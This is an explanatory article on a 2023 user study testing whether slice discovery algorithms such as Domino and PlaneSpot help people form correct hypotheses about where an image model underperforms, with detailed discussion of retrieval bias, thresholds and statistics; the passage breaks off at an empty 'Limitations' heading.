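# Do slice discovery algorithms help people find where a model fails? The 2023 user study by Johnson, Cabrera, Plumb and Talwalkar

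## How tools for finding model failures were judged before the study

A slice discovery algorithm takes the test images of a computer-vision model and returns small sets of them, called slices, in which the model makes many errors. A person is then meant to look at each slice and describe where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran a user study to test whether these descriptions are true. People gave true descriptions more often after looking at slices from one algorithm, Domino, than after looking at randomly chosen errors. Many descriptions were still false, though, and how well a description fitted the slice did not indicate whether it was true.

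Nari Johnson, Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Gregory Plumb and Ameet Talwalkar did the study largely at Carnegie Mellon University. They had already built a slice discovery algorithm and a benchmark of their own, and they argued for a user study by pointing to what earlier tests of such tools had not checked.

Accuracy over a whole test set is an average, so it can hide poor performance on a small group. The study's motivating example is a model that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the test set holds 1,000 photographs of stop signs, 50 of them with snow, and that the model finds the sign in 931 of the 950 ordinary photographs but in only 20 of the snowy ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy in snow is only 40%. A company that knew this could collect more photographs in snowy regions or avoid deploying the model where it snows. If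 the company wrongly believed that the model failed in snow, it would waste that effort, and retraining might even make the model worse on other groups.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and have learned to rely on the chest drain, a device doctors use to treat the condition. Such models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

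If every photograph had a weather label, anyone could find the snow problem by comparing the model's average performance on photographs with and without snow. But image collections often have only the labels that the model has to predict. Adding group labels by hand is slow, and somebody has to think of the right group first. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) point out that this is hard because a vision model might do badly on a particular age group, pose, background or lighting condition, and the list has no obvious end. Slice discovery algorithms therefore work without group labels, using only the trained model and a set of images with their class labels.

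### Slices, groups and coherence

A slice is a set of images that an algorithm returns. A group is every image in a class that fits some description, whether or not the model gets it right. Twenty photographs of missed stop signs in snow could make up a slice, while the group "stop signs in snow" also includes the ones the model found.

The difference matters because these algorithms select for errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. An algorithm could return just the 10% it gets wrong, and a user who saw only those images might conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

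That imaginary slice is also coherent, meaning that its images share one concept that a person can name. Researchers want coherent slices because nobody can act on a group of images that have nothing in common, even if the model gets every one of them wrong. The zebra slice is coherent and has a high error rate, but it is still misleading.

### How Domino and PlaneSpot work

Johnson and colleagues tested two algorithms. One of them, Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first uses CLIP to turn each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give similar vectors to an image and a text that fits it. Domino then compresses long vectors to 128 numbers.

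Domino then fits a mixture model, which describes the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. In an ordinary mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters), only an image's position decides where it belongs. Domino's version is "error-aware": each cluster also has its own typical true labels and its own typical predictions. The fitting procedure adjusts the clusters to make this quantity as large as possible:

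$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction, while $j$ runs over the clusters. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to position. When $\gamma$ is small, the clusters tend to hold images that look alike, though the model may do well on them. Raising it tends to group errors of the same type, but the clusters may be less coherent. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which favours grouping by error, and Johnson and colleagues kept that default.

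Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where predictions and true labels differ most. When all the images belong to one class, as in the 2023 study, this amounts to ranking clusters by error rate.

PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, starts with the activations of the last hidden layer of the model under test. It uses scvis, a program originally made for identifying cell types in biology, to reduce each image's activations to two coordinates on a plane. PlaneSpot rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. It then clusters the resulting points with a Gaussian mixture, using a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.

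Eyuboglu and colleagues found that simply appending a measure of error to each image's vector often fails, probably because the vector's many other numbers outweigh it. PlaneSpot's vectors contain only two other numbers.

PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours large clusters. A cluster of ten images with eight errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. A cluster of a hundred images with forty errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, so it ranks higher even though its error rate is lower.

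### Automated scores

The easiest way to judge such an algorithm is to measure its slices. Spotlight, developed by d'Eon and colleagues, searches the model's representation for a compact region of at least a set size where the average loss (a graded measure of how wrong the predictions are) is as high as possible. To test it, they fitted an ordinary Gaussian mixture to the same representation and compared the sizes and losses of its clusters with those of Spotlight's regions. On three of four datasets, the first region Spotlight found had a higher loss than any of the clusters.

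In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) presented a tool called Barlow. It extracts visual features with a second model, trained to withstand small changes to its input, and then grows a small decision tree that separates failures from successes. They scored each resulting cluster by its error rate and its error coverage, the share of all errors that fall inside it. The model they examined had an error rate of 31% on photographs of purses. The rate rose to 42% on those where a feature that seemed to respond to buckles was weak, and these photographs contained 64% of the errors.

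Neither error rate nor size measures coherence, and a random sample of errors would score well on both. They don't rule out the zebra problem either, because the algorithm selects for a high error rate. Barlow is less prone to this problem than the others because its clusters include every image on one side of a threshold, even those the model gets right. Still, a user who reads the purse cluster as "no buckle" may be describing a different group from the one the threshold selects.

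A more demanding test is to plant a failure and see whether the algorithm finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and a known group on which the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower. They planted the failures by making a subclass rare in the training data, by correlating the class with another attribute, or by corrupting part of a subclass's labels. Of the settings, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. To score an algorithm, they took the top ten images in each slice and counted how many belonged to the planted group. They report that Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with a planted correlation, however, a naive method that sorts images by true label and prediction beat Domino's mixture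 model.

This kind of test gives credit only for finding failures that were already known. A trained model is likely to have others, and an algorithm is penalized for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues recognized this problem and ran further tests on simulated predictions, in which the errors outside the planted group were scattered at random.

Plumb and colleagues went further in that direction with SpotCheck, a benchmark of computer-drawn images. The model classifies each image by whether it contains a square, while other shapes, colours, sizes and textures vary. The researchers chose groups of images for the model to fail on, such as "images with orange striped squares and text on a grey background". They gave every training image in these groups the wrong label, then confirmed that the trained model was right about 99% of the time outside the groups and almost never inside them. They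 could therefore treat the groups as a complete list of the model's failures, and count a tool's false alarms as well as its misses.

Their scoring was also stricter. A slice belongs to a planted group if at least 80% of its images come from that group. The algorithm has found the group if the slices belonging to it cover at least 80% of the group's images between them. Plumb and colleagues ran 100 such configurations, with one to three planted groups in each. They then repeated this with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The average share of planted groups found was as follows.

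| Algorithm | SpotCheck (drawn images) | COCO (photographs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The researchers developed PlaneSpot themselves, and its lead over Domino is less certain than it looks in the table. When they gave Domino the model's representation instead of CLIP's, Domino's SpotCheck score rose to 0.80. So most of the gap probably comes from CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web and may not represent coloured squares well. On COCO, each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.05, half the gap between them, and Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with a single, broadly defined planted group.

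The low COCO scores stand out more. Even with the looser thresholds, the best algorithm missed about half of the planted groups. The COCO experiment also shares some of the uncertainty of earlier evaluations. The models learned all their intended failures in only 65 of 90 configurations, they probably had natural failures as well, and false alarms were again impossible to count. Plumb and colleagues add that nobody knows whether failures planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

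A third automated approach has a machine describe the slice, which Domino can do as a final step. It averages the CLIP vectors of the images in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which leaves roughly what sets the slice apart. It then returns the phrase whose text vector best matches the result. For one set of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The top phrase named the planted group or gave a synonym in 35% to 41% of the settings with photographs, depending on the type of planted failure, and the name was among the top ten in 49% to 57%.

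That is impressive given 10,000 candidates, but Johnson and colleagues cite later work in which such machine-written descriptions were often nonsensical. A phrase can also accurately describe the images in a slice even if the model doesn't fail on the whole group the phrase names. In these settings, the researchers knew the model failed on the group only because they had planted the failure.

### People as judges

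When people did look at the slices, they mostly judged coherence, and they were often the algorithm's inventors. d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a model that predicts gender from faces. They described one slice as faces in profile, another as mostly young children, and another as shadowed or obscured faces. They wrote that the clusters from a rival method "share little in common beyond their labels". They used the dataset's labels for age and race to confirm some of their descriptions of who was in each slice, but this did not show how the model performed on all the young children in the dataset. With chest X-rays, they could not say what some slices had in common because they lacked radiology training.

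Singla and colleagues ran the evaluation most like the later study. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft for one-hour sessions and asked them to imagine being about to deploy an image classifier. Each practitioner inspected failures from two sets of images, described the clusters and proposed remedies. All 14 could describe the features behind at least one set, and ten could describe both. They proposed many remedies, most often collecting more data. One said they would check whether most of the tiger cats in the training data had green backgrounds and, if so, add more varied photographs.

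The study shows that engineers can interpret a cluster and get ideas from it, but nobody checked whether their descriptions were right. If the descriptions were wrong, the engineers would have been just as enthusiastic and would have collected the wrong photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues did no such study for Domino, but listed controlled user studies as future work, to learn when its descriptions are useful in practice.

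### Testing on a defined task

Talwalkar had been making a broader version of this complaint about interpretability, the field that tries to show people how models reach their outputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Valerie Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues argued that researchers optimise their methods for narrow technical objectives but advertise them for broad purposes such as "debugging" or "trust". They proposed treating each method as a potential diagnostic, like an X-ray, that is useful only for a specific problem and only after researchers have tested it on that problem. For example, researchers can test whether a method reveals that a model detects tennis rackets by looking for a person nearby, whereas "debugging a vision model" is too vague to test.

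*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, April 2023) reported two tests by their group of whether explanations improve people's decisions. In the first, with the financial company Feedzai, fraud analysts saw real online transactions with a model's score and, in some conditions, an explanation of the score. None of the three popular explanation methods tested improved the analysts' decisions. The second test was a stand-in for matching submitted papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods believed that the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's prediction. A highlighting method designed for the task did improve decisions. This suggests that people can use extra information, but that their belief that it helps is a poor measure of whether it does.

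Plumb and colleagues had already sketched how to run such a test for slice discovery in an appendix to their benchmark paper. A user looks at a tool's output and writes a description, such as "zebras outside". The researchers then gather new images that fit the description, regardless of whether the model gets them right, and measure its accuracy on them. The procedure doesn't require a list of the model's true failures. It also works for any tool whose output a person can put into words, so it could compare slice discovery with very different methods. Plumb and colleagues called the procedure simple but labour-intensive.

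They had tried the second step themselves on a claim from earlier work that a model recognised tench, a freshwater fish, partly by the hands holding it. If so, the model should do badly on tench without people. They collected 40 photographs each of tench held by people, in nets and underwater from Google Images. The model was right on all 40 held by people, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. "Tench without people" was thus too broad a description. "Tench underwater" seemed more accurate, though four more errors than for tench in nets, out of 40 photographs, is weak evidence for that too.

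## How the study tested users' hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues checked 180 hypotheses using the procedure that Plumb and colleagues had outlined, but on a much larger scale. Each hypothesis was a participant's description of a group on which the model supposedly underperformed.

### The model and the slices

The images came from MS-COCO, which Plumb and colleagues had also used. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Microsoft COCO* as 328,000 photographs with labels for 91 types of object that a four-year-old would recognise. The images suited a user study because participants needed no special knowledge to understand them.

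The researchers took a ResNet-18, a small, widely used image network already trained on another collection, and fine-tuned it on 15% of the photographs. They used another 10% to choose the best version of the model and kept the remaining 75% as a test set, to give the algorithms many images to search. They planted no failures, so the model's errors arose in ordinary training.

The model predicts which types of object appear in a photograph, but not where they are. Johnson and colleagues call this "object detection" in the paper, but in a workshop abstract they call the model an image classification model. They ran the algorithms on one object type at a time, using only photographs that contained it, so every error was a missed object rather than a false alarm.

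The researchers picked five object types at random from those the model detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each type, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they used four random samples of misclassified images per type, to imitate a developer looking through unsorted errors. With four slices for each of the five object types in each of the three conditions, the study had 60 slices.

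### What participants saw and did

The 15 participants were full-time computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had practical experience. The researchers wanted people with this background because most slice discovery tools are meant for model developers. Participants worked online in their own time, took 30 to 55 minutes and each received a $20 gift card.

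Each participant saw 12 slices, four from each condition, with a different object type for each condition. One person might see PlaneSpot's slices for trains, Domino's for giraffes and the baseline's for skis. One person's answers therefore can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the object. Across participants the design was balanced, because three people saw each slice. The researchers also randomised the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour one of them.

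A tutorial introduced the task with the example of a model that was right on 86.6% of images of tennis rackets with people but only 41.2% of those without. Before viewing the slices for each object type, participants saw the model's accuracy on that type and 40 random images of it, which gave them some of the context a developer would already have.

Participants then saw one slice at a time, as a grid of 20 images with red borders around the model's errors. For Domino and PlaneSpot, these were the 20 images that best fitted the cluster, which could include some the model got right. The baseline slices contained only errors. Participants knew that an algorithm had produced each slice but not which one. They might have noticed that some slices contained only errors, but they had no way of knowing why.

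For each slice, participants wrote a description, clicked on all the images that matched it and rated from 1 to 5 how hard the slice was to describe. They also estimated the model's accuracy on images of that kind and rated their confidence in the estimate, but the research hypotheses concern only the first three answers.

In an early pilot, participants could describe the model's failures however they liked, and they often combined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Earlier researchers had assumed that each slice corresponds to a single group, and the study's researchers wanted to test the tools as their inventors had proposed using them. So in the main study they asked participants for one concept that fitted as many of the images as possible. If 15 images showed tennis rackets with dogs and five showed rackets with people, participants were supposed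 to write "tennis rackets with dogs". The description also had to be clear enough for someone else to apply to a new image. For example, "tennis rackets designed for children" was acceptable, but "small tennis rackets" was too vague.

The instructions required participants to give the description that best fitted the slice, even if they doubted that the model failed on the whole group. They could express that doubt only by giving a high accuracy estimate. A false hypothesis is therefore evidence against the workflow of describing a slice and believing the description, but not necessarily against the participant's judgement.

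### The five research hypotheses

The researchers had five hypotheses of their own about how the study would turn out:

1. More of the participants' hypotheses would be correct for slices from Domino and PlaneSpot than for baseline slices.
2. Participants would find the algorithms' slices easier to describe.
3. More of the images in the algorithms' slices would match the participant's hypothesis.
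4. For the algorithms' slices, the number of matching images would not predict whether the hypothesis was correct.
5. Different people would write different hypotheses for the same slice.

The fourth is a test of the zebra problem. It measures coherence as the number of matching images out of 20. Johnson and colleagues note that other measures may also be valid.

The fifth hypothesis came from a pilot in which most participants disagreed about the same slice. To test it, two annotators judged whether pairs of participants' hypotheses described the same group of images. The researchers counted a pair as different only if neither annotator had called the two synonymous, so pairs on which the annotators disagreed counted as the same.

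### The performance gap

A hypothesis is correct if the model does much worse on the group than on the class as a whole. The researchers define the performance gap as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ is the set of all test images in the class, and $\Phi$ is the set of images in $D$ that fit the hypothesis. Each image $x$ has a true label $y$, and $\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gap is the model's accuracy on the class minus its accuracy on the group that fits the hypothesis. In the invented stop-sign example at the start, the gap is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

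In the main analysis, a hypothesis is correct if the gap exceeds 20 percentage points. This standard is strict for large groups because the group counts toward the class average. Suppose a group makes up half of a class, and the model's accuracy is 40% on the group and 80% on the rest. The class average is then 60%, so the gap is exactly 20 points and the hypothesis is not counted as correct, although the two halves differ by 40 points. The tutorial had instead compared images inside the group with images outside it.

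### Finding images that fit a hypothesis

Calculating the true gap requires identifying every image in the class that fits the hypothesis. To check "people feeding a giraffe", someone would have to go through all the giraffe photographs in the test set, then repeat this for the next giraffe hypothesis. The researchers considered this impractical for 180 hypotheses, so they estimated the gap from samples.

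Johnson and colleagues first edited each hypothesis into a phrase that usually began "a photo of a [class] and". They then used CLIP to score how well every test image in the class matched the phrase. This followed *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), which used CLIP to retrieve test images in a tool for finding failures. That tool puts likely failures first, which helps users find errors but would bias an estimate of accuracy. Johnson and colleagues instead ranked the images only by how well they matched the phrase.

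They then inspected up to 80 of the highest-ranked images by hand and kept the first 40 that matched, or fewer if they could not find 40. They did this because in one exploratory check, only 48% of the top images fitted the hypothesis. One likely reason is that CLIP often matches the words in a text but ignores how they relate, so an image of people standing near a giraffe may score well for "people feeding a giraffe". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces this weakness to the matching of images with text. Simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors could tell whether a scene contained an object with an unusual combination of features, even among dozens of other objects, so the vectors hold some information about how features are combined.

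The researchers wrote a labelling guide to make the manual step consistent. For the giraffe hypothesis, an image counted only if it contained a person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had food in its mouth. They checked each rule against the images the participant had selected to make sure it reflected what the participant meant. While labelling, they did not know which condition a hypothesis came from or how often the model was wrong on the images they selected.

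If the researchers found fewer than 15 images that matched a hypothesis, they excluded it from the analysis of correctness. This removed 44 of the 180 hypotheses and left 136. The appendix lists 51 for the baseline, 41 for PlaneSpot and 43 for Domino, which total 135, one fewer. By those counts, the baseline lost nine of its 60 hypotheses, PlaneSpot lost 19 and Domino lost 17. A hypothesis could be excluded because its group was rare or because CLIP ranked the matching images too low, so the results provide little evidence about narrow descriptions.

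Samples of this size also give noisy estimates of accuracy. Even if the images were drawn at random from the group, the standard error could be as high as 13 percentage points with 15 images and 8 points with 40. The result for a single hypothesis near the 20-point threshold is therefore uncertain, though averages over many hypotheses are more reliable.

### What to compare the sample with

A bigger problem is that the images were not chosen at random. CLIP tends to rank photographs higher when the object is easy to see, and the model does well on those. The researchers noticed this when they compared the model's accuracy on each whole class with its accuracy on the 100 images from that class that best fitted "a photo of [class]".

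| Class | Accuracy on the 100 CLIP-retrieved images | Accuracy on the whole class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Train | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Giraffe | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Skis | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Broccoli | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Johnson and colleagues suggest that CLIP is biased toward "iconic" views, in which nothing hides the object. This bias is a poor fit for MS-COCO, which Lin and colleagues deliberately filled with cluttered scenes, for instance by searching the web for "dog + car" instead of "dog". They believed that recognition systems already did fairly well on iconic views.

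Later work supports the explanation. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, matched MS-COCO photographs with the names of single objects. For OpenAI's CLIP, the best match among four objects was the large one 51% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if size made no difference. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, found that CLIP focuses mainly on the most iconic object in MS-COCO photographs and often misses the others. Neither finding explains why skis show the opposite pattern. Perhaps photographs dominated by skis lack the skiers and slopes that help the model recognise skis.

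The researchers compared the sample for a hypothesis with the 100 CLIP-retrieved images instead of the whole class, because both samples probably have the same bias. This choice can change whether a hypothesis counts as correct. For example, if the model had an accuracy of 0.60 on the images retrieved for a hypothesis about broccoli, the hypothesis would be correct when compared with the CLIP sample, where accuracy is 0.88 and the gap is 0.28, but false when compared with the whole class, where accuracy is 0.58 and the gap is −0.02.

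Which answer is closer to the truth depends on how much CLIP's tendency to select easy images raised the measured accuracy of 0.60. If it added 30 points, as it did for broccoli in general, the model's true accuracy on the group is 0.30 and the true gap is 0.28. If it added nothing, the true gap is −0.02. For a rare group, the 80 inspected images may include nearly all the matching ones, so this tendency would have little effect. In that case, the main method probably overstates the gap for every class except skis, where it understates it.

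The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways. One kept the same images for each hypothesis but compared them with the whole class. If CLIP did pick easier images from the group, this comparison understates the gap, so it is the more cautious test for most classes. For skis, it probably overstates the gap.

The other alternative, contrastive retrieval, used CLIP to calculate how likely each image was to match the hypothesis rather than the plain class description. With CLIP's usual formula, this amounts to ranking images by the difference between the two similarity scores. In an example with invented scores, the hypothesis is "broccoli on pizza" and the class description is "a photo of broccoli". A clear view of broccoli beside a pizza scores 0.31 for the hypothesis and 0.30 for the class description, while a pizza with a few scattered florets scores 0.28 and 0.22. Ordinary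 retrieval ranks the clear view first, but contrastive retrieval ranks the pizza with florets first because its difference is 0.06 instead of 0.01.

In the exploratory check, 75% of the inspected images from contrastive retrieval matched the hypothesis, up from 48% with ordinary retrieval. Contrastive retrieval also left enough images to test 160 of the 180 hypotheses. But it tends to select photographs in which the object is unusually hard to recognise, which makes the accuracy gap look too large. Even among images that the researchers had confirmed as matching, the model's accuracy was 30% with contrastive retrieval and 47% with ordinary retrieval. This 17-point difference comes from the search method alone and is almost as large as the gap required for a hypothesis to count as correct.

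## What the study found and how firm the findings are

Johnson and colleagues could check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct at the 20-point threshold. This share varied a lot depending on which slices participants had seen.

| Condition | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Likely count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 35% | 6.7% | 18 of 51 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9% | 20 of 41 |
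| Domino | 73% | 6.8% | 32 of 44 |

The researchers reported only percentages for each condition, so the counts are a reconstruction. They are almost certainly right, because they add up to 70 of 136 and reproduce the published test statistic (F = 7.281). The appendix gives group sizes of 51, 44 and 43, with 44 for PlaneSpot instead of the 41 stated above. Those sizes add up to 138 instead of 136, and they don't fit the reported percentages, since no whole number of correct hypotheses out of 44 gives 49% and none out of 43 gives 73%.

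The researchers ran an analysis of variance on the three conditions and then compared each pair with Tukey's test, which corrects for making three comparisons. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was significant (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot just missed the usual cutoff of 0.05 (p = 0.059).

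In their introduction, Johnson and colleagues write that participants were more likely to form correct hypotheses with either algorithm than with the baseline. That is true of this sample, but a rough 95% interval for PlaneSpot's advantage runs from 7 percentage points worse than the baseline to 34 points better, so the study does not establish whether PlaneSpot helps.

The 44 excluded hypotheses probably don't overturn Domino's lead. Even if all 16 of Domino's were false and all nine of the baseline's were correct, 53% of Domino's hypotheses would be correct, compared with 45% of the baseline's, although a difference that small would not be significant. PlaneSpot's figure could be anywhere from 33% to 65%, depending on how many of its excluded hypotheses were correct.

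### Other thresholds and estimates

The 20-point threshold is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the tests with six others. These are the p-values for each pair of conditions:

| Threshold (points) | Domino vs baseline | PlaneSpot vs baseline | Domino vs PlaneSpot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
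| 30 | 0.0004 | 0.042 | 0.35 |
| 35 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant at every threshold in the table. PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30 points, and I would not read much into that, because Tukey's test corrects for comparing three pairs of conditions but not for trying seven thresholds. The three conditions ranked in the same order at every threshold up to 50 points.

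The method of estimating the gap matters more. The share of correct hypotheses at the 20-point threshold was as follows.

| Condition | CLIP sample of the class (main analysis) | Whole class | Contrastive retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |
| Baseline | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, and Domino's lead over the baseline is significant in each. Its lead over PlaneSpot is significant only with contrastive retrieval (p = 0.03), and in the whole-class comparison it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

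The comparison between Domino and the baseline is much firmer than any single percentage. Depending on the estimate, between about one in ten and almost half of the hypotheses from Domino were false. Even the lowest estimate is a reason to check a hypothesis before spending money on it.

All three estimates also share a weakness. To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues searched every test image in the class, including those in the slice that had prompted the hypothesis, although they describe the images they used as new data. Suppose a search finds 40 images that match a hypothesis about trains. Ten are errors from the slice, and the model is right on 24 of the other 30. Its measured accuracy is 24 out of 40, or 60%, compared with 81% on the comparison sample for trains, so the hypothesis counts as correct. But on the 30 images the participant had not seen, the model's accuracy is 80%,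 one point below the comparison sample.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) give an example of how much this can matter in *Measurement Under Selection*. They split a set of benchmark questions for a language model in two and searched one part for properties associated with more or fewer errors. Only one property stood out clearly from the results with randomly shuffled labels. Error rates for questions with and without it differed by 36 points in the part they searched, but by only 5 points in the other. They note that selection probably exaggerated the difference, though the true difference need not be zero.

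The baseline slices also came from the test set, so this problem affects all three conditions and can't by itself explain Domino's lead. But it may have affected Domino more, because Domino and the researchers' search for matching images both relied on CLIP. A search for images matching a hypothesis based on a Domino slice may therefore have returned images from the same cluster, including many of the same errors.

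That may partly explain why PlaneSpot was not ahead of Domino here, although it had found more planted failures in the researchers' own benchmark. Another possible reason is that the failures in the user study were natural rather than planted. The study can't separate these explanations, and the difference between the two algorithms may be partly chance.

### Matching images and ease of description

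Participants found the algorithms' slices more coherent than the baseline's. On average, 12.9 of the 20 images matched the participant's hypothesis for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for the baseline. Participants also rated the algorithms' slices as easier to describe. All four differences from the baseline were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Johnson and colleagues swap the labels of the research hypotheses about these two measures in their results section, but the data support both.

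The results varied widely around the averages. For 30% of the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot, fewer than ten images matched, so the algorithms often returned slices that no single description fitted well.

Participants could find a description for almost nine out of 20 randomly chosen errors. Many of those descriptions were probably broad, which would fit with the fact that the researchers had to exclude fewer baseline hypotheses for lack of matching images.

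Domino and PlaneSpot were practically tied on both measures. An evaluation that measured only coherence, as most earlier ones did, would have rated them equally good, even though 73% of the hypotheses from one and 49% from the other were correct, a difference that may not be real.

### Why coherence does not imply correctness

Even if a description fits most of the images in a slice, the model may not underperform on the full set of images that match it. Researchers often assumed otherwise in earlier evaluations. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a slice contains only failures on photographs of zebras with people, yet the model is right on 90% of all photographs of zebras with people. If its accuracy on all zebras is also 90%, the performance gap is zero.

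What the user lacks is a comparison with the rest of the class. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on the class, $a$ the share of the class's errors that fit the description, and $b$ the share of all its images that fit. By Bayes' rule, the error rate on the group is $ea/b$, so the gap between the whole class and the group is

$$\mathrm{Gap}=e\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right)$$

The model's error rate on giraffes was 0.17. If a description fits 60% of the errors but only 20% of all giraffe photographs, the gap is 0.17 × (3 − 1) = 0.34, or 34 points, and the hypothesis is correct. If it fits 60% of both, the gap is zero. For the gap to exceed 20 points, a description has to be more than twice as common among the errors as among all giraffe photographs.

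A random sample of errors gives a fair estimate of $a$, and the 40 random images that participants saw beforehand gave them a rough idea of $b$. They can't estimate $a$ from an algorithm's slice, because the algorithm picks images that resemble each other, so the number of matching images mostly reflects how well the clustering worked.

To test the assumption, Johnson and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the number of matching images and the performance gap was 0.08 (p = 0.47). The correlation between the number of matching images and whether the hypothesis was correct was 0.06 (p = 0.60). Correlations were just as low with the other two estimates of the gap. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were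 correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

This is good evidence that a coherent slice doesn't guarantee a correct hypothesis. By the main estimate, two in five of the hypotheses that best fitted their slices were false. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), which presents a tool for collecting all the examples that fit a description, cites the study as evidence that models often don't underperform on the complete group. That is a fair reading, although a hypothesis counted as "false" in the study may still describe a group with a performance gap of, say, 15 points.

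The study is too small to rule out that coherence helps somewhat. The correlations rest on about 85 hypotheses, which gives a 95% interval for the first correlation of roughly −0.14 to 0.29. A true correlation near 0.3 would be useful in practice. For example, if half of the hypotheses counted as coherent, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that about 76% of the coherent ones and 46% of the others were correct. The estimates of the gap are also noisy, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero.

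It also doesn't show that the zebra problem caused the false hypotheses. A participant might instead have named the wrong feature, such as "giraffes with people" when the model actually failed because the giraffes were far away. Either mistake would lead to a false hypothesis about a coherent slice.

Researchers still use coherence as a measure. In *HiBug2* (2025), Muxi Chen, Chenchen Zhao and Qiang Xu asked four practitioners whether they preferred the new tool or its predecessor. The practitioners judged the coherence of the slices, the range of attributes covered, the practical value for debugging and the user experience, but not whether the model failed on the groups described.

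### Disagreement between participants

Three participants saw each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three wrote synonymous hypotheses for only 25% of the slices, two of the three agreed for 45%, and all three wrote different hypotheses for 30%. All three agreed on the "broccoli on pizza" slice, for example.

Of the 120 pairs of hypotheses, 48 counted as synonymous under the researchers' lenient rule, but the annotators disagreed about 22 of these. If both annotators had to judge a pair synonymous, only 26 pairs would remain, and participants could have been unanimous on at most eight of the 40 slices.

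However, the study counted two descriptions as synonyms only if they covered exactly the same images. The instructions gave "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as an example of descriptions that are not synonymous, because a child can be in the picture without eating. A developer who believed either description would probably collect much the same photographs, so some of the disagreement is about wording or scope and has little practical consequence.

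Different hypotheses about a slice can also both be correct. Plumb and colleagues had found that slice discovery algorithms often merge several planted failures into one slice, and that this explained a significant part of the algorithms' misses. If a slice mixes silhouetted giraffes with giraffes next to zebras, and participants can name only one concept, they may choose different ones even if each has found a real failure. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use such differences by discussing several hypotheses. But participants' disagreement is still evidence against the idea that each slice has one meaning obvious to any user.

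### Limitations

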